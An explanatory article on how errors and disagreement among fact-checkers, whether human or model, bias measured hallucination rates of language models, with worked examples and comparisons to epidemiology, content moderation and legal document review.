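# Fact-checker disagreement and labelling error in estimates of how often AI systems state falsehoods

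## How a falsehood rate is measured and where the labels come from

The falsehood rate of an AI system is the share of its factual statements that are false. Developers report it when they release a language model (a system that produces text in answer to a prompt), and researchers use it to compare models. It is often called the "hallucination rate". In this field, a hallucination is an invented or unsupported statement in a model's output.

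To measure a system's falsehood rate, someone has to collect a sample of its statements, have a checker decide which ones are false, and count those. The checker may be a person, a panel of people or another language model. Checkers make mistakes, and on some statements they also disagree for good reasons.

Checkers' errors hardly mattered a few years ago, because the systems were wrong so often. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) asked early commercial models for biographies and compared each fact with Wikipedia, which supported only 58 percent of what ChatGPT wrote. A checker who errs on two or three claims in a hundred still gives a fair picture of a system like that. But developers now publish rates near 1 percent for some models and settings, and at that level the same checker would be wrong more often than the system. Rates that low are far from universal. *GauntletScore*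 (2026) cites a leaderboard from the company Vectara, dated 22 October 2026, which tests how faithfully models summarise a supplied document. On it, the latest releases from four leading developers, including OpenAI and Google, had rates between 6.5 and 19.2 percent.

### The proposal to certify truthful AI

Low rates matter for policy as well as for advertising. In *Truthful AI* (2021), Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues proposed that society hold AI systems to a stricter standard of truthfulness than it applies to people. Their standard forbids "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that a contemporary AI system should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. They preferred truthfulness to honesty (saying only what one believes) partly because a judge can check a statement against the world without settling what it means for a machine to believe something.

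Two kinds of institution would apply the standard: certifiers, which would test a system before release, and adjudicators, which would rule on particular statements challenged afterwards. Both would need a way to judge whether a statement is false. Evans and colleagues suggested cheap automatic checks for most statements and an expensive, transparent investigation for uncertain cases, and they conceded that any mechanism would make errors.

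They also noted that if a system produces a negligent falsehood on 1 input in 1,000, the test needs at least thousands of inputs, so machines will have to do part of the judging. They named efficiency and the choice of inputs that resemble real use as the two big challenges for such a test. The accuracy of the labels is a third, and arguably the worst, because a certifier can buy more inputs, but it is much less clear where to find a checker that wrongly labels fewer than one true statement in a thousand as false.

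### One measurement, step by step

Suppose a user asks a chatbot about the Danube and gets this answer: "The Danube is the longest river in Europe. It begins at Donaueschingen in Germany, runs through or along ten countries, and empties into the Black Sea."

The answer is one item in a sample, and the prompts used to produce the sample affect the result. In Min and colleagues' test of biographies, the share of ChatGPT's facts that were supported fell from 80 percent to 16 percent as the subjects became rarer. A falsehood rate therefore depends on the prompts as well as the system. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published alongside the model, uses both prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations and prompts from public test sets.

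The next step is to split the answer into claims, each a single checkable statement. The Danube answer contains four: the river is the longest in Europe, it begins at Donaueschingen, it runs through or along ten countries, and it empties into the Black Sea. Splitting matters because a sentence can contain both true and false claims, as Min and colleagues found in 40 percent of ChatGPT's sentences. In OpenAI's procedure, a language model splits the answer, with instructions to make each claim self-contained, replace pronouns with names and list repeated claims once.

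Some researchers keep sentences whole. In their study of long machine-written research reports, *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) gave each sentence the worst verdict on any of its parts. This avoids splitting errors but changes the measured rate. One doubtful detail about the Danube's source would make the whole second sentence fail, including the part about the Black Sea. Counting individual claims carries the opposite risk, because a developer could lower the rate by having the system add many obviously true ones, as Evans and colleagues pointed out.

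The checker then looks for evidence. Min and colleagues allowed only English Wikipedia, so their score measures whether Wikipedia supports a claim, which is a little different from whether the claim is true. OpenAI's automatic checker takes claims in batches of ten and can run up to three web searches for each. Where the search stops affects the verdict. One of Min's annotators marked the claim that Zamfir Arbore had worked for the newspaper *Românul* as unsupported, although Wikipedia contained the fact on the newspaper's page instead of his own.

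Each claim then gets a verdict, usually true, false or some version of "unsure". Two of the Danube verdicts are easy. The first claim is false because the Volga is longer, and the claim that the river empties into the Black Sea is true. The count of ten countries is also correct, but it includes Moldova, which has only a few hundred metres of the bank. Suppose a hurried checker misses Moldova, counts nine, and labels the claim false. The verdict on the claim about Donaueschingen depends on what one means by a river's source. The town has a spring that bears the name of the Danube's source, but the longer of the two headstreams rises well upstream, near Furtwangen. Suppose the checker labels this claim true.

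The last step is to count the false claims. The checker marked two of the four claims as false, which gives a falsehood rate of 50 percent. In fact, one claim is false, two are true and one has no settled verdict, so the correct rate is 25 percent, or 33 percent without the unsettled claim.

Whether irrelevant facts are counted can change a model's score substantially. For biographies written by PerplexityAI, a model with web search, Min and colleagues report that 64.9 percent of the material was supported, 11.1 percent was not supported and 14.8 percent was irrelevant to the question, with refusals making up the rest. Their headline score of 71.5 percent includes the irrelevant facts in the denominator, which implies an error rate of 28.5 percent. Excluding those facts roughly halves the rate, to about 14.6 percent, without changing any labels.

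### Who assigns the labels, and what they cost

Crowd workers, whom researchers hire through online platforms, are the cheapest labellers. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) reports a cost of about £0.41 for each three-way annotated example. Those workers judged the sentiment of a text, which requires no research, so fact-checking should cost more. Crowd workers may also do it badly. *Real-World Summarization* (2025) reports spending almost £800 on crowd judgements of machine-written summaries. Only 24 percent of the workers passed an attention check designed to be easy, despite participant screening and several pilots. The researchers concluded that crowd workers do not suit tasks with long texts and potentially subjective judgements.

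Freelancers can do better when the evidence is all in one place. Min and colleagues paid theirs 15 to 25 dollars an hour, or about 4 dollars for a biography of 26 to 41 facts, which is 10 to 15 cents per claim. Checking claims against the open web costs far more. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) paid about 7.50 dollars per claim for three professional annotations, so a test with 10,000 claims would cost about 75,000 dollars.

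Subject experts can cost even more, mostly because of the time they need. Huang and colleagues paid doctoral students about 30 dollars an hour to check reports in their own specialities. The work took over 400 hours, and a single hard claim could take several hours. *Metric Match* (2026) cites a rate of up to 500 dollars an hour for labelling by oncologists.

These prices explain the appeal of the third source of labels, another language model. *MUCH* (2025), a multilingual set of model-written claims, got its labels from about 13,000 requests to two OpenAI models, which cost roughly 50 dollars in total. The saving depends on the model. The sentiment study estimates a cost of a quarter of a cent per example for a model run on the researchers' own machines and about 36 cents for an expensive commercial one, which is close to the crowd workers' price.

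Machine labels still need an independent check, and in practice people provide it. *MUCH* compared its machine labels with those of two human annotators on 511 claims. OpenAI had people independently assess claims from the production-style conversations, and they agreed with its automatic checker on 75 percent of them. The human-labelled sample is usually much smaller than the machine-labelled one, and any errors in the human labels carry over into the validation.

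### Truth against label

Every claim with a settled verdict is either true or false, and the checker labels it one or the other. The table shows the four possible combinations for an invented sample of 1,000 claims.

| | Checker labels it false | Checker labels it true | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim is false | 90 (true positives) | 10 (false negatives) | 100 |
| Claim is true | 18 (false positives) | 882 (true negatives) | 900 |
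| Total | 108 | 892 | 1,000 |

"Positive" here means "labelled false", as a positive medical test means that the test has found the disease. A false positive is thus a true claim that the checker labels false, like the ten countries of the Danube. A false negative is a false claim that the checker labels true. The other quantities follow from the table:

- The true rate, θ, is the share of claims that are actually false: 100 of 1,000, or 10 percent.
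- The apparent rate, p, is the share that the checker labels false: 108 of 1,000, or 10.8 percent.
- Sensitivity, s, is the share of false claims that the checker labels false: 90 of 100, or 90 percent.
- The false-positive rate, f, is the share of true claims that the checker labels false: 18 of 900, or 2 percent.
- Specificity is the share of true claims that the checker labels true, which is 1 − f, or 98 percent.

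The apparent rate is close to the true one only because the 18 true claims wrongly labelled false happen to roughly offset the 10 false claims that were missed. At lower true rates, the two kinds of error balance less closely.

An evaluator normally sees only the bottom row of the table. Filling in the rest requires a calibration sample, which is a set of claims that have both the checker's label and a reference label that the evaluator treats as correct. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) state in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that they take human judgement as the truth and assume that people either agree or have a fixed way of resolving their disagreements. That is a reasonable starting point for the statistics, but a reference label may itself be wrong.

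Papers differ in what they count as a positive, which affects the meaning of sensitivity and specificity. Lee and colleagues, like many who write about language models as judges, measure accuracy instead of falsehood, so they count an answer that the judge marks correct as a positive. This swaps sensitivity and specificity relative to this section. Their example judge, with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, rejects 10 percent of correct answers and accepts 30 percent of incorrect ones. In the terms used here, it has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a false-positive rate of 0.1. Other papers, like this section, count a suspected falsehood as a positive. For example, *HalluPeer* (2026), a test of tools that look for hallucinations in scientific peer reviews, reports that Claude Opus 4.7 found 85 percent of real hallucinations at a false-positive rate of 0.3 percent. Using a figure from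 one kind of paper in a formula from the other, without converting it, gives the wrong correction.

### Sampling error, label noise and ambiguity

Three different things can make a measured rate wrong or doubtful, and people often discuss them as if they were one.

Sampling error arises because only some claims are checked. If claims are independent, the standard error of a measured share p is √(p(1 − p)/n), where n is the number of claims. At a rate of 1 percent, the 95 percent margin of error is about ±0.6 percentage points with 1,000 claims and ±0.2 with 10,000. Errors tend to cluster within an answer, so the real margins are wider. A test can also miss rare errors entirely. A system that errs on 1 input in 1,000 has about a 37 percent chance of making no errors on 1,000 inputs. Checking more claims is a simple but expensive way to reduce sampling error.

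Collecting more claims does not reduce label noise, which consists of wrong labels on claims that do have a correct verdict. If the checker in the table labelled a million claims of the same kind, it would still mark 2 percent of the true ones as false. The apparent rate would settle very precisely at 10.8 percent, although the true rate would still be 10 percent. Ordinary error bars do not reveal this error because, as Lee and colleagues observe, existing methods for putting error bars on model evaluations rely on the assumption that the judge's labels are true.

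When a claim is ambiguous, careful and informed checkers can defensibly reach different verdicts, so no single label is correct. The source of the Danube is one example. Evans and colleagues give another, the statement that Everest is the biggest mountain in the world, which is true by height but false by volume. They would score each reading separately and weight it by how likely a listener is to understand the statement that way. Many datasets instead require annotators to choose one label. *MUCH* uses binary labels, partly because a "neutral" option had caused most disagreements between annotators. Removing that option makes the labels tidier, but the claims that would have been labelled neutral remain unsettled.

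*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) audits 606 flags that a verifier raised on answers about heart disease. Of these, 284 were real hallucinations, 235 were the verifier's own errors (label noise), and 87 were deviations between sources or mismatches between versions, where the verdict seems to depend on which document one takes as the standard. Counting every flag as a hallucination would have overstated the confirmed number by a factor of more than two. The audit covers only what the verifier flagged, so it does not measure how many errors the verifier missed.

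## Why labelling errors can exceed the falsehood rate being measured

The claims that a checker flags, meaning those that it labels false, include both real falsehoods and false positives, and the apparent rate counts the two together. A share θ of all claims is false, and the checker flags a share s of those, which contributes sθ. The remaining share, 1 − θ, is true, and the checker flags a share f of those, which contributes f(1 − θ). The apparent rate is therefore

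p = sθ + f(1 − θ)

For the invented sample of 1,000 claims, a tenth of which were false, this gives 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.02 × 0.90 = 0.108, or 10.8 percent, as in the table.

Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. Edwards and colleagues note in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (2026) that such measurement errors often bias epidemiologists' estimates. Lee and colleagues apply the formula to language models that act as judges.

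The formula requires only that every claim have a settled verdict and that s and f be the checker's average rates on the false and true claims in this particular sample. The checker may find some claims much harder than others, since only the averages matter. Problems start when an evaluator borrows s and f from a different set of claims, which may be easier. An evaluator who knows both rates well can solve the formula for θ and so correct the measured rate.

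### A worked example with 10,000 claims

Suppose a model produces 10,000 claims, of which 50 are false, so the true falsehood rate is 0.5 percent. Suppose also that a fact-checker catches 80 percent of the false claims and wrongly flags 1 percent of the true ones.

| | Checker flags it | Checker passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim is false | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Claim is true | about 100 | about 9,850 | 9,950 |
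| Total | about 140 | about 9,860 | 10,000 |

The apparent rate is 1.4 percent, nearly three times the true rate. Only 40 of the 140 flags (29 percent) are correct, so most of the flagged claims are true.

This happens even though the checker labels 98.9 percent of the claims correctly. Accuracy is a poor guide when almost every claim is true, because a checker that marked all 10,000 claims as true without reading them would score 99.5 percent.

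Gelman and Carpenter (2020), in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*, give the textbook medical version of this problem. If 1 percent of people have a disease and a test is 95 percent accurate for both the sick and the healthy, then testing 1,000 people should produce 9.5 correct positives and 49.5 false ones. A person who tests positive has only a 16 percent chance of being ill, although most people would guess closer to 95 percent. The same thing happens in the sample of claims, where true claims outnumber false ones by 199 to 1, so a small share of true claims mislabelled as false can outnumber the false claims labelled correctly.

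### How the bias depends on the true rate

If θ is the model's falsehood rate and f is the checker's false-positive rate, the checker's false positives outnumber the model's falsehoods when f(1 − θ) > θ, or equivalently when θ < f/(1 + f). When f is 1 percent, this threshold is 0.99 percent. Because f is small, the threshold is nearly equal to f. As a rule of thumb, then, if the model states falsehoods less often than the checker wrongly flags true claims, most of the claims the checker flags are true.

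This threshold does not depend on the checker's sensitivity, and improving sensitivity can even make the measured rate less accurate. If the checker in the example caught all 50 falsehoods instead of 40, the apparent rate would rise from 1.4 to 1.5 percent, further from the true 0.5. Halving its false-positive rate would lower the apparent rate to 0.9 percent. To measure a low rate, an evaluator with limited resources should therefore usually use them to reduce false positives. Someone who wants to find and fix individual falsehoods might reasonably improve sensitivity instead.

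At higher true rates the bias goes the other way. Subtracting θ from both sides of the formula gives

p − θ = f − (f + 1 − s)θ

The right-hand side is zero at θ = f/(f + 1 − s), which is 4.8 percent for the checker in the example. Below that rate, the checker overstates the falsehood rate because the true claims it wrongly flags outnumber the false claims it misses. Above it, the missed false claims are more numerous, so the checker understates the rate. The table shows the same checker at several true rates.

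| True rate | Apparent rate | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00% | 0% |
| 0.1% | 1.08% | 7% |
| 0.5% | 1.40% | 29% |
| 1% | 1.79% | 45% |
| 4.8% | 4.8% | 80% |
| 10% | 8.9% | 90% |
| 20% | 16.8% | 95% |

Lee and colleagues give the example of a judge that rejects 10 percent of correct answers and accepts 30 percent of incorrect ones. This judge's score matches a model's true accuracy only when that accuracy is 75 percent. The score overstates the accuracy of models below that level and understates the accuracy of models above it, so leaving it uncorrected most disadvantages the developers of the best systems.

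In the top row of the table, a model that never states a falsehood still gets an apparent rate of 1 percent, because the checker flags 1 percent of its true claims. No improvement to the model can bring the expected score below f. A very low published rate is therefore some evidence that the checker rarely flags true claims. If a checker flags only 0.4 percent of a large sample, its false-positive rate on those claims cannot be much above 0.4 percent. Readers cannot tell from the score alone how many of those flags are mistakes, which could be nearly all of them or nearly none.

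Collecting more claims makes the problem harder to notice. With 500 claims, the 95 percent margin of error around the example's apparent rate is about one percentage point, so the interval includes the true rate of 0.5 percent. With 10,000 claims the interval runs from about 1.2 to 1.6 percent, and with a million from 1.37 to 1.42 percent. A reader who trusted either of these narrower intervals would confidently reject the true rate.

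### Comparing two models

People often care less about a model's exact falsehood rate than about whether a new model is better than the old one. The checker's errors partly cancel in this comparison if s and f are the same for both models. The difference between the models' apparent rates is then (s − f) times the difference between their true rates, so with any checker that is better than chance, the better model still has the lower expected score.

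But the improvement looks much smaller than it is. Suppose the new model halves the true rate from 0.5 to 0.25 percent. The apparent rate falls only from 1.40 to 1.20 percent, a reduction of about 14 percent instead of 50. A certifier trying to distinguish a model with a true rate of 0.1 percent from one with 0.2 percent would have to rely on apparent rates of 1.08 and 1.16 percent.

The smaller difference is also harder to detect. With a perfect checker, an evaluator would need about 9,400 independent claims from each model to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the halving at the usual 5 percent significance level. The checker in the example raises that number to about 51,000, because its false positives add random variation to both scores and its missed falsehoods shrink the gap between them.

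All of this assumes that the checker errs equally often on both models' claims, which may not be true. Suppose the new model writes about more obscure details, for which evidence is harder to find, and this raises the checker's false-positive rate on its claims from 1.0 percent to 1.2 percent. That increase is enough to hide the entire halving of the falsehood rate. If the false-positive rate were 1.5 percent, the new model's measured falsehood rate would be 1.7 percent, and it would look worse than the old model. Changing the checker between releases could have the same effect, so published rates from different checkers are very hard to compare. Lee and colleagues warn that some apparent advances in the literature may come from errors in judging rather than better models.

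Researchers who evaluate search engines faced a similar problem well before language models were used as judges. Carterette and Soboroff (2010), in *The Effect of Assessor Errors on IR System Evaluation*, examined what happens when some of the people judging search results make large, systematic errors. The errors had little effect on averages but could greatly change how the systems ranked.

### When Pinterest corrects its measurements

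The same problem arises in content moderation, where the rates being measured are even lower. Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, estimates each day what share of views goes to content that violates a given policy. A language model labels a random sample weighted towards popular and risky items, and the company's statisticians then adjust for the weighting. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) analyses how labelling errors affect the result.

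In one hypothetical case, violations make up 0.1 percent of views and the labeller's false-positive rate is also 0.1 percent. If the labeller catches 90 percent of violations, the measured rate is 0.19 percent, which is 90 percent above the true rate. About half of the items it flags are not violations. These figures only illustrate the formula, because Pinterest keeps its own rates confidential.

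Their analysis shows why false positives matter so much more than misses. Dividing the bias by the true rate gives the relative error, f/θ − (f + 1 − s). The false-positive term, f/θ, grows without limit as violations become rarer, but missed violations can lower the estimate by at most 100 percent, however rare violations are. Even if the labeller caught only half of the violations instead of 90 percent, the estimate would still be 50 percent too high. Pinterest therefore designs its prompts to minimise false positives while still catching a minimum share of violations.

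The company does not correct the measured rate by default. Dobi and colleagues recommend a correction once the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate, or once the gap between the model's labels and human labels approaches the smallest change the system is meant to detect. They leave smaller errors uncorrected because estimating a small false-positive rate takes many human-checked negatives, and the uncertainty in that estimate carries over into the corrected rate.

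The rule is fairly lenient, since about one flag in ten is wrong at the threshold, but it would still be hard to meet in tests of factual accuracy. In the 10,000-claim example, the false-positive rate is about 70 percent of the measured rate, far above Pinterest's threshold for correcting. An evaluator who measured a falsehood rate of 1 percent could skip the correction only if the checker wrongly flagged fewer than one true claim in a thousand. Even with the 0.3 percent false-positive rate that *HalluPeer* reported for Claude Opus 4.7, an evaluator would need to correct any measured rate below 3 percent.

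Another advantage for Pinterest is that its experts usually find wrongly flagged content to be borderline, so an inflated rate still reflects something that might bother users. Fact-checkers may lack this advantage because they can flag claims that are true, as when a checker miscounts the countries along the Danube.

Drawing on experience with the system, Dobi and colleagues attribute day-to-day changes in the measured rate for many policies more to the quality of the labelling decisions and shifts in the mix of topics than to sampling error. When labelling quality is the limit, they say, more labels alone do not help, and the team has to improve the prompt and have people check selected items.

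### The Santa Clara antibody survey

In early April 2020, researchers tested 3,330 residents of Santa Clara County, California, for antibodies to the virus that causes COVID-19. Fifty, or 1.5 percent, tested positive. Bendavid, Mulaney and colleagues (2020), in *COVID-19 Antibody Seroprevalence in Santa Clara County, California*, weighted the sample to match the county's population by sex, ethnicity and postal code, adjusted for errors in the test, and estimated that between 2.49 and 4.16 percent of residents had antibodies. This implied 48,000 to 81,000 infections, 50 to 85 times the number of confirmed cases, and a death rate of 0.12 to 0.2 percent among the infected, compared with earlier estimates of 0.5 to 1 percent from areas with outbreaks. Critics soon objected to how the researchers adjusted for an unrepresentative sample and handled uncertainty about the test's false-positive rate.

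The survey took false positives into account. The test had been run on 401 blood samples that should have contained no antibodies, and it was correctly negative for 399 of them. This suggests a false-positive rate of 0.5 percent, which would produce about 17 false positives among 3,330 people, so most of the 50 positives would be true.

However, two false positives in 401 samples give only a rough estimate of the false-positive rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.1 to 1.7 percent. A rate of 1.7 percent would produce about 57 false positives on average, more than the total number of positives the survey found. Bendavid and colleagues warned that if the test's false-positive rate exceeded 2.1 percent, their estimate would drop below 1 percent and its uncertainty range would include zero.

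Gelman and Carpenter reanalysed the data with a model that treats the infection rate and both of the test's error rates as unknown and estimates them together. Their 95 percent interval for the infection rate among people like those in the sample was 0 to 1.8 percent. They then added further studies of the test, which the survey team had collected for a revised draft, and let the error rates vary between studies. The interval became 0.1 to 2.1 percent, but its upper limit depended heavily on how much they let the test's sensitivity vary. With weak assumptions about that variation, the upper limit rose to 16 percent.

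They found that the data were compatible with the original claims and also with almost no infections, so the data could not support a claim that infections were at least 50 times the confirmed cases. They did not conclude that the original estimate was wrong or that nobody in the county had caught the virus.

The survey team published a final version in 2021, *COVID-19 antibody seroprevalence in Santa Clara County, California*, with data from 18 assessments of the test. It gives an adjusted rate of 1.2 percent before weighting (interval 0.7 to 1.8 percent) and 2.8 percent after weighting (interval 1.3 to 4.2 percent). The narrower intervals rest on much more data about the test. But Gelman and Carpenter had already objected to the earlier draft's simple pooling of such assessments, because the test's error rates appeared to differ between them by more than chance would explain. If they do,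 the many samples from other laboratories are weaker evidence about the false-positive rate in this survey than their number suggests.

An evaluator measuring falsehood rates is in the same position as the survey team. If the checker wrongly flags two of 400 true claims during validation, the evaluator can conclude very little about a model whose apparent falsehood rate is 1.5 percent. The validation claims may also differ in kind from those the model produces.

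### Whether the errors cancel

A checker misses some falsehoods and wrongly flags some true claims. These errors may offset each other, leaving the total about right even when many individual labels are wrong.

The errors cancel exactly only when there are as many false positives as missed falsehoods. For a given checker, this happens only when the true rate is at the crossing point, f/(f + 1 − s). For the checker in the 10,000-claim example, the crossing point is 4.8 percent, and the apparent rate stays within a tenth of the true rate when the true rate is between about 3.2 and 9.1 percent. Someone using this checker to test a model whose true rate is in that range can reasonably rely on the objection.

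When the true falsehood rate is 0.5 percent, a checker with a false-positive rate of 1 percent cannot miss enough falsehoods to offset its false positives. Among 10,000 statements, it would wrongly flag about 100 true ones, but there are only 50 falsehoods to miss. Even if it missed all 50, its apparent rate would be about 1 percent, twice the true one. For any false-positive rate f, the errors cannot cancel when the true rate is below f/(1 + f). For them to cancel at a true rate of 0.5 percent, a checker with a sensitivity of 80 percent would need a false-positive rate of about 0.1 percent.

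A checker can also underestimate a low falsehood rate. A cautious checker that flags a claim only when it finds a clear contradiction might wrongly flag just 0.05 percent of true claims and catch half of the false ones. If the true falsehood rate were 0.5 percent, it would report 0.3 percent. Each checker has a crossing point, the rate at which its wrong flags and missed falsehoods cancel out. A published rate is too high if it falls below that point and too low if it falls above it. A developer can move the crossing point by making the checker stricter or more lenient.

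Legal document search provides real examples of errors that cancel and errors that do not. In a lawsuit, each side may have to hand over every document relevant to the other side's requests, and lawyers use search software to find them. *Overview of the TREC 2009 Legal Track*, by Hedin, Tomlinson and colleagues, describes an annual evaluation of such software. Assessors first judged whether each document in a sample was relevant. The participating teams could then appeal against individual judgements, and an authority on the topic made the final decision.

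Across all topics, the assessors marked 5,386 documents as relevant and 41,913 as irrelevant. Appeals overturned 1,552 of the relevant labels and 1,100 of the irrelevant ones. The corrected number of relevant documents was 4,934, only 8 percent below the original count, because most of the more than 2,600 wrong labels offset each other in the total.

On individual topics, the removals and additions did not balance. For one topic, the assessors had marked 1,631 documents as relevant, and appeals removed 882 of these and added 50, which cut the count roughly in half. For another, they had marked 105 of 7,129 documents as relevant, and appeals removed 50 and added 169, which more than doubled the count to 224.

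The second of these topics had a low rate, about 3 percent after correction, but the assessors still understated it because their crossing point was even lower. Judging by the appeals, they had found only about a quarter of the relevant documents and had wrongly marked about 0.7 percent of the irrelevant ones as relevant. With those error rates, the formula gives a crossing point just under 1 percent.

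These counts cover only the errors that someone appealed. All other judgements stood, and the teams may have looked harder for mistakes that hurt their own scores. In *Assessor error in stratified evaluation*, Webber, Oard and colleagues (2010) proposed having an authority verify a sample of the judgements and estimating the error rates from that sample, so that the estimates don't depend on who chooses to appeal.

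## How often fact-checkers agree, and what agreement statistics show

Few evaluators have an authority who can settle whether a label is right, so most give the same claims to two or more checkers and report how often the verdicts match. This is fairly cheap and doesn't require knowing the correct answers.

The rate at which two fact-checkers disagree sets a minimum for their error rate. When they give opposite labels to a claim with a settled verdict, exactly one of them is wrong, so two checkers who split on 2 percent of such claims have an average error rate of at least 1 percent. Their actual error rate could be higher, however often they agree, because both can make the same mistake, for instance by relying on the same inaccurate web page.

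### Four measures of agreement

Percent agreement is the share of claims on which two checkers give the same verdict. It can be high even when the checkers are careless. Two checkers who each labelled a random 1.5 percent of claims false, without reading any, would agree on about 97 percent of the claims.

Cohen's kappa (κ) tries to subtract this kind of luck:

κ = (pₐ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₐ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. If the first checker labels a share p₁ of claims false and the second a share p₂, then pₑ = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). Kappa is 1 when the checkers always agree, 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often. Fleiss' kappa is a version for more than two checkers. Researchers often describe a kappa of 0.41 to 0.60 as "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 as "substantial" and anything higher as "almost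 perfect". These terms come from the statisticians Landis and Koch, who acknowledged that the boundaries were arbitrary, as *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* points out.

Krippendorff's alpha (α) equals 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected if all the labels were shuffled at random. It works with any number of checkers and with missing labels. On an ordered scale, it can also count "true" versus "mostly true" as a smaller disagreement than "true" versus "false".

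Gwet's AC1 uses the same formula as kappa but a different estimate of chance. With two verdicts,

pₑ = 2π(1 − π)

where π is the average share of claims that the two checkers label false. The idea is that checkers agree by luck only on claims where they are guessing, and that they rarely guess when nearly all claims clearly belong in one category. This estimate of chance agreement is at most 0.5, when the checkers label half the claims false, and it approaches zero as one label becomes rare.

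### A thousand claims with few falsehoods

Suppose two checkers label the same 1,000 claims. Both label 5 claims "false" and 975 "true". They disagree on the other 20, and each checker labels 10 of those "false".

They agree on 980 claims, or 98 percent. Each checker has flagged 15 claims, so the chance agreement for kappa is 0.015² + 0.985² = 0.9705, and

κ = (0.98 − 0.9705) / (1 − 0.9705) = 0.32

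Krippendorff's alpha is also 0.32. For AC1, the chance agreement is 2 × 0.015 × 0.985 = 0.0296, and

AC1 = (0.98 − 0.0296) / (1 − 0.0296) = 0.98

Another useful figure is the agreement on the "false" verdict alone. Of the 15 claims that either checker flags, the other also flags 5, which is 33 percent. (When the two checkers flag different numbers of claims, the usual formula is 2a/(2a + b + c), where a is the number that both flag and b and c are the numbers that only one of them flags.)

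The table compares this sample with two others that have the same number of split verdicts, again divided evenly between the checkers.

| Both say false | Both say true | Split | Agreement | Kappa | AC1 | Agreement on "false" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 490 | 490 | 20 | 98% | 0.96 | 0.96 | 98% |
| 5 | 975 | 20 | 98% | 0.32 | 0.98 | 33% |
| 0 | 980 | 20 | 98% | −0.01 | 0.98 | 0% |

When half the claims are false, all the measures are about equally high. They diverge when falsehoods are rare because kappa's estimate of chance agreement is then much higher than AC1's. In the middle row, kappa's estimate is about 970 agreements and AC1's is about 30.

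When the falsehood rate is low, agreement on "false" matters most, because the rate is calculated from the number of "false" verdicts. AC1 and percent agreement don't measure agreement on "false" separately. Each has nearly the same value in the bottom two rows, although the checkers in the last row never agree on a falsehood.

Comparing the checkers' totals also fails to show how uncertain the falsehood rate is. In the middle row, both checkers report a rate of 1.5 percent, but the true rate is 0.5 percent if only the claims both flagged are false, and 2.5 percent if every flagged claim is false. The top row also has 20 splits, but there they could only move the rate between 49 and 51 percent.

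### The dispute over kappa

Many medical statisticians, however, call this combination of high agreement and low kappa a paradox and treat it as a defect of kappa. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* warns that the problem tends to appear once one of two outcomes makes up more than 60 percent of cases, and it recommends AC1 instead of kappa.

Kappa can fall without the checkers getting any worse, as its critics rightly say. Suppose two checkers each catch 80 percent of false claims and wrongly flag 1 percent of true ones, like the checker in the earlier 10,000-claim example, and their errors are independent. If half the claims are false, the checkers agree on 83 percent of all claims and kappa is 0.65. If only 0.5 percent are false, they agree on 98 percent, but kappa is 0.23.

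However, the checkers agree less in the second sample about which claims are false, which matters for a falsehood rate. A claim flagged by one checker has a 79 percent chance of being flagged by the other in the first sample and a 24 percent chance in the second. Kappa also falls, whereas AC1 rises from 0.67 to 0.98. Both coefficients depend heavily on the share of false claims, so neither allows a fair comparison between samples where that share differs.

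The choice of coefficient can also change how reliable the same labels appear. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, two raters assessing patients for schizoid personality disorder had a kappa of 0.565 ("moderate") and an AC1 of 0.757 ("substantial"). *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* advises against applying these Landis and Koch terms to AC1, because AC1 values are not comparable with kappa values.

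The gap between agreement statistics is even larger in a recent legal study. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, tested whether language models notice when a court case does not support the point a lawyer cites it for. To validate the test, three legal analysts each labelled the same ten citations from legal briefs. All three agreed on 80 percent of them, and AC1 was 0.85, but Fleiss' kappa was −0.07. Verma reported AC1 as the main figure because kappa is unstable when one label dominates.

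With ten citations and three analysts, only one pattern of labels produces those numbers. All three analysts gave the common label to eight citations, and on each of the other two, one analyst chose the rarer label. No two analysts gave the rarer label to the same citation, so the AC1 of 0.85 is no evidence that they could recognise it consistently, though ten citations are too few to show that they couldn't.

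Small samples generally make agreement statistics imprecise. If two checkers each flag 1.5 percent of claims and both label the same 100 claims, each will flag only one or two. Even with 1,000 claims, the 33 percent agreement on "false" has a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 16 to 56 percent.

### Professional fact-checkers and their rating scales

Snopes and PolitiFact, two American fact-checking organisations, sometimes rate the same public claim. Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *"Fact-checking" fact checkers*, used text matching to find 749 claims that Snopes rated between 2016 and 2022 and that PolitiFact seemed to have rated as well. The two gave identical ratings to 521 of them (70 percent). Merging "mostly true" with "true" and "mostly false" with "false" raised agreement only to 74 percent.

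The researchers then examined the 228 conflicts by hand and sorted them by cause:

| Reason for the different ratings | Claims |
|---|---|
| Snopes has extra categories, such as "Miscaptioned" and "Satire" | 98 |
| The two focused on different aspects of the claim | 59 |
| The claims were similar but not the same | 57 |
| Snopes rated the claim "Unproven" before PolitiFact rated it "False" | 13 |
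| The two contradicted each other | 1 |

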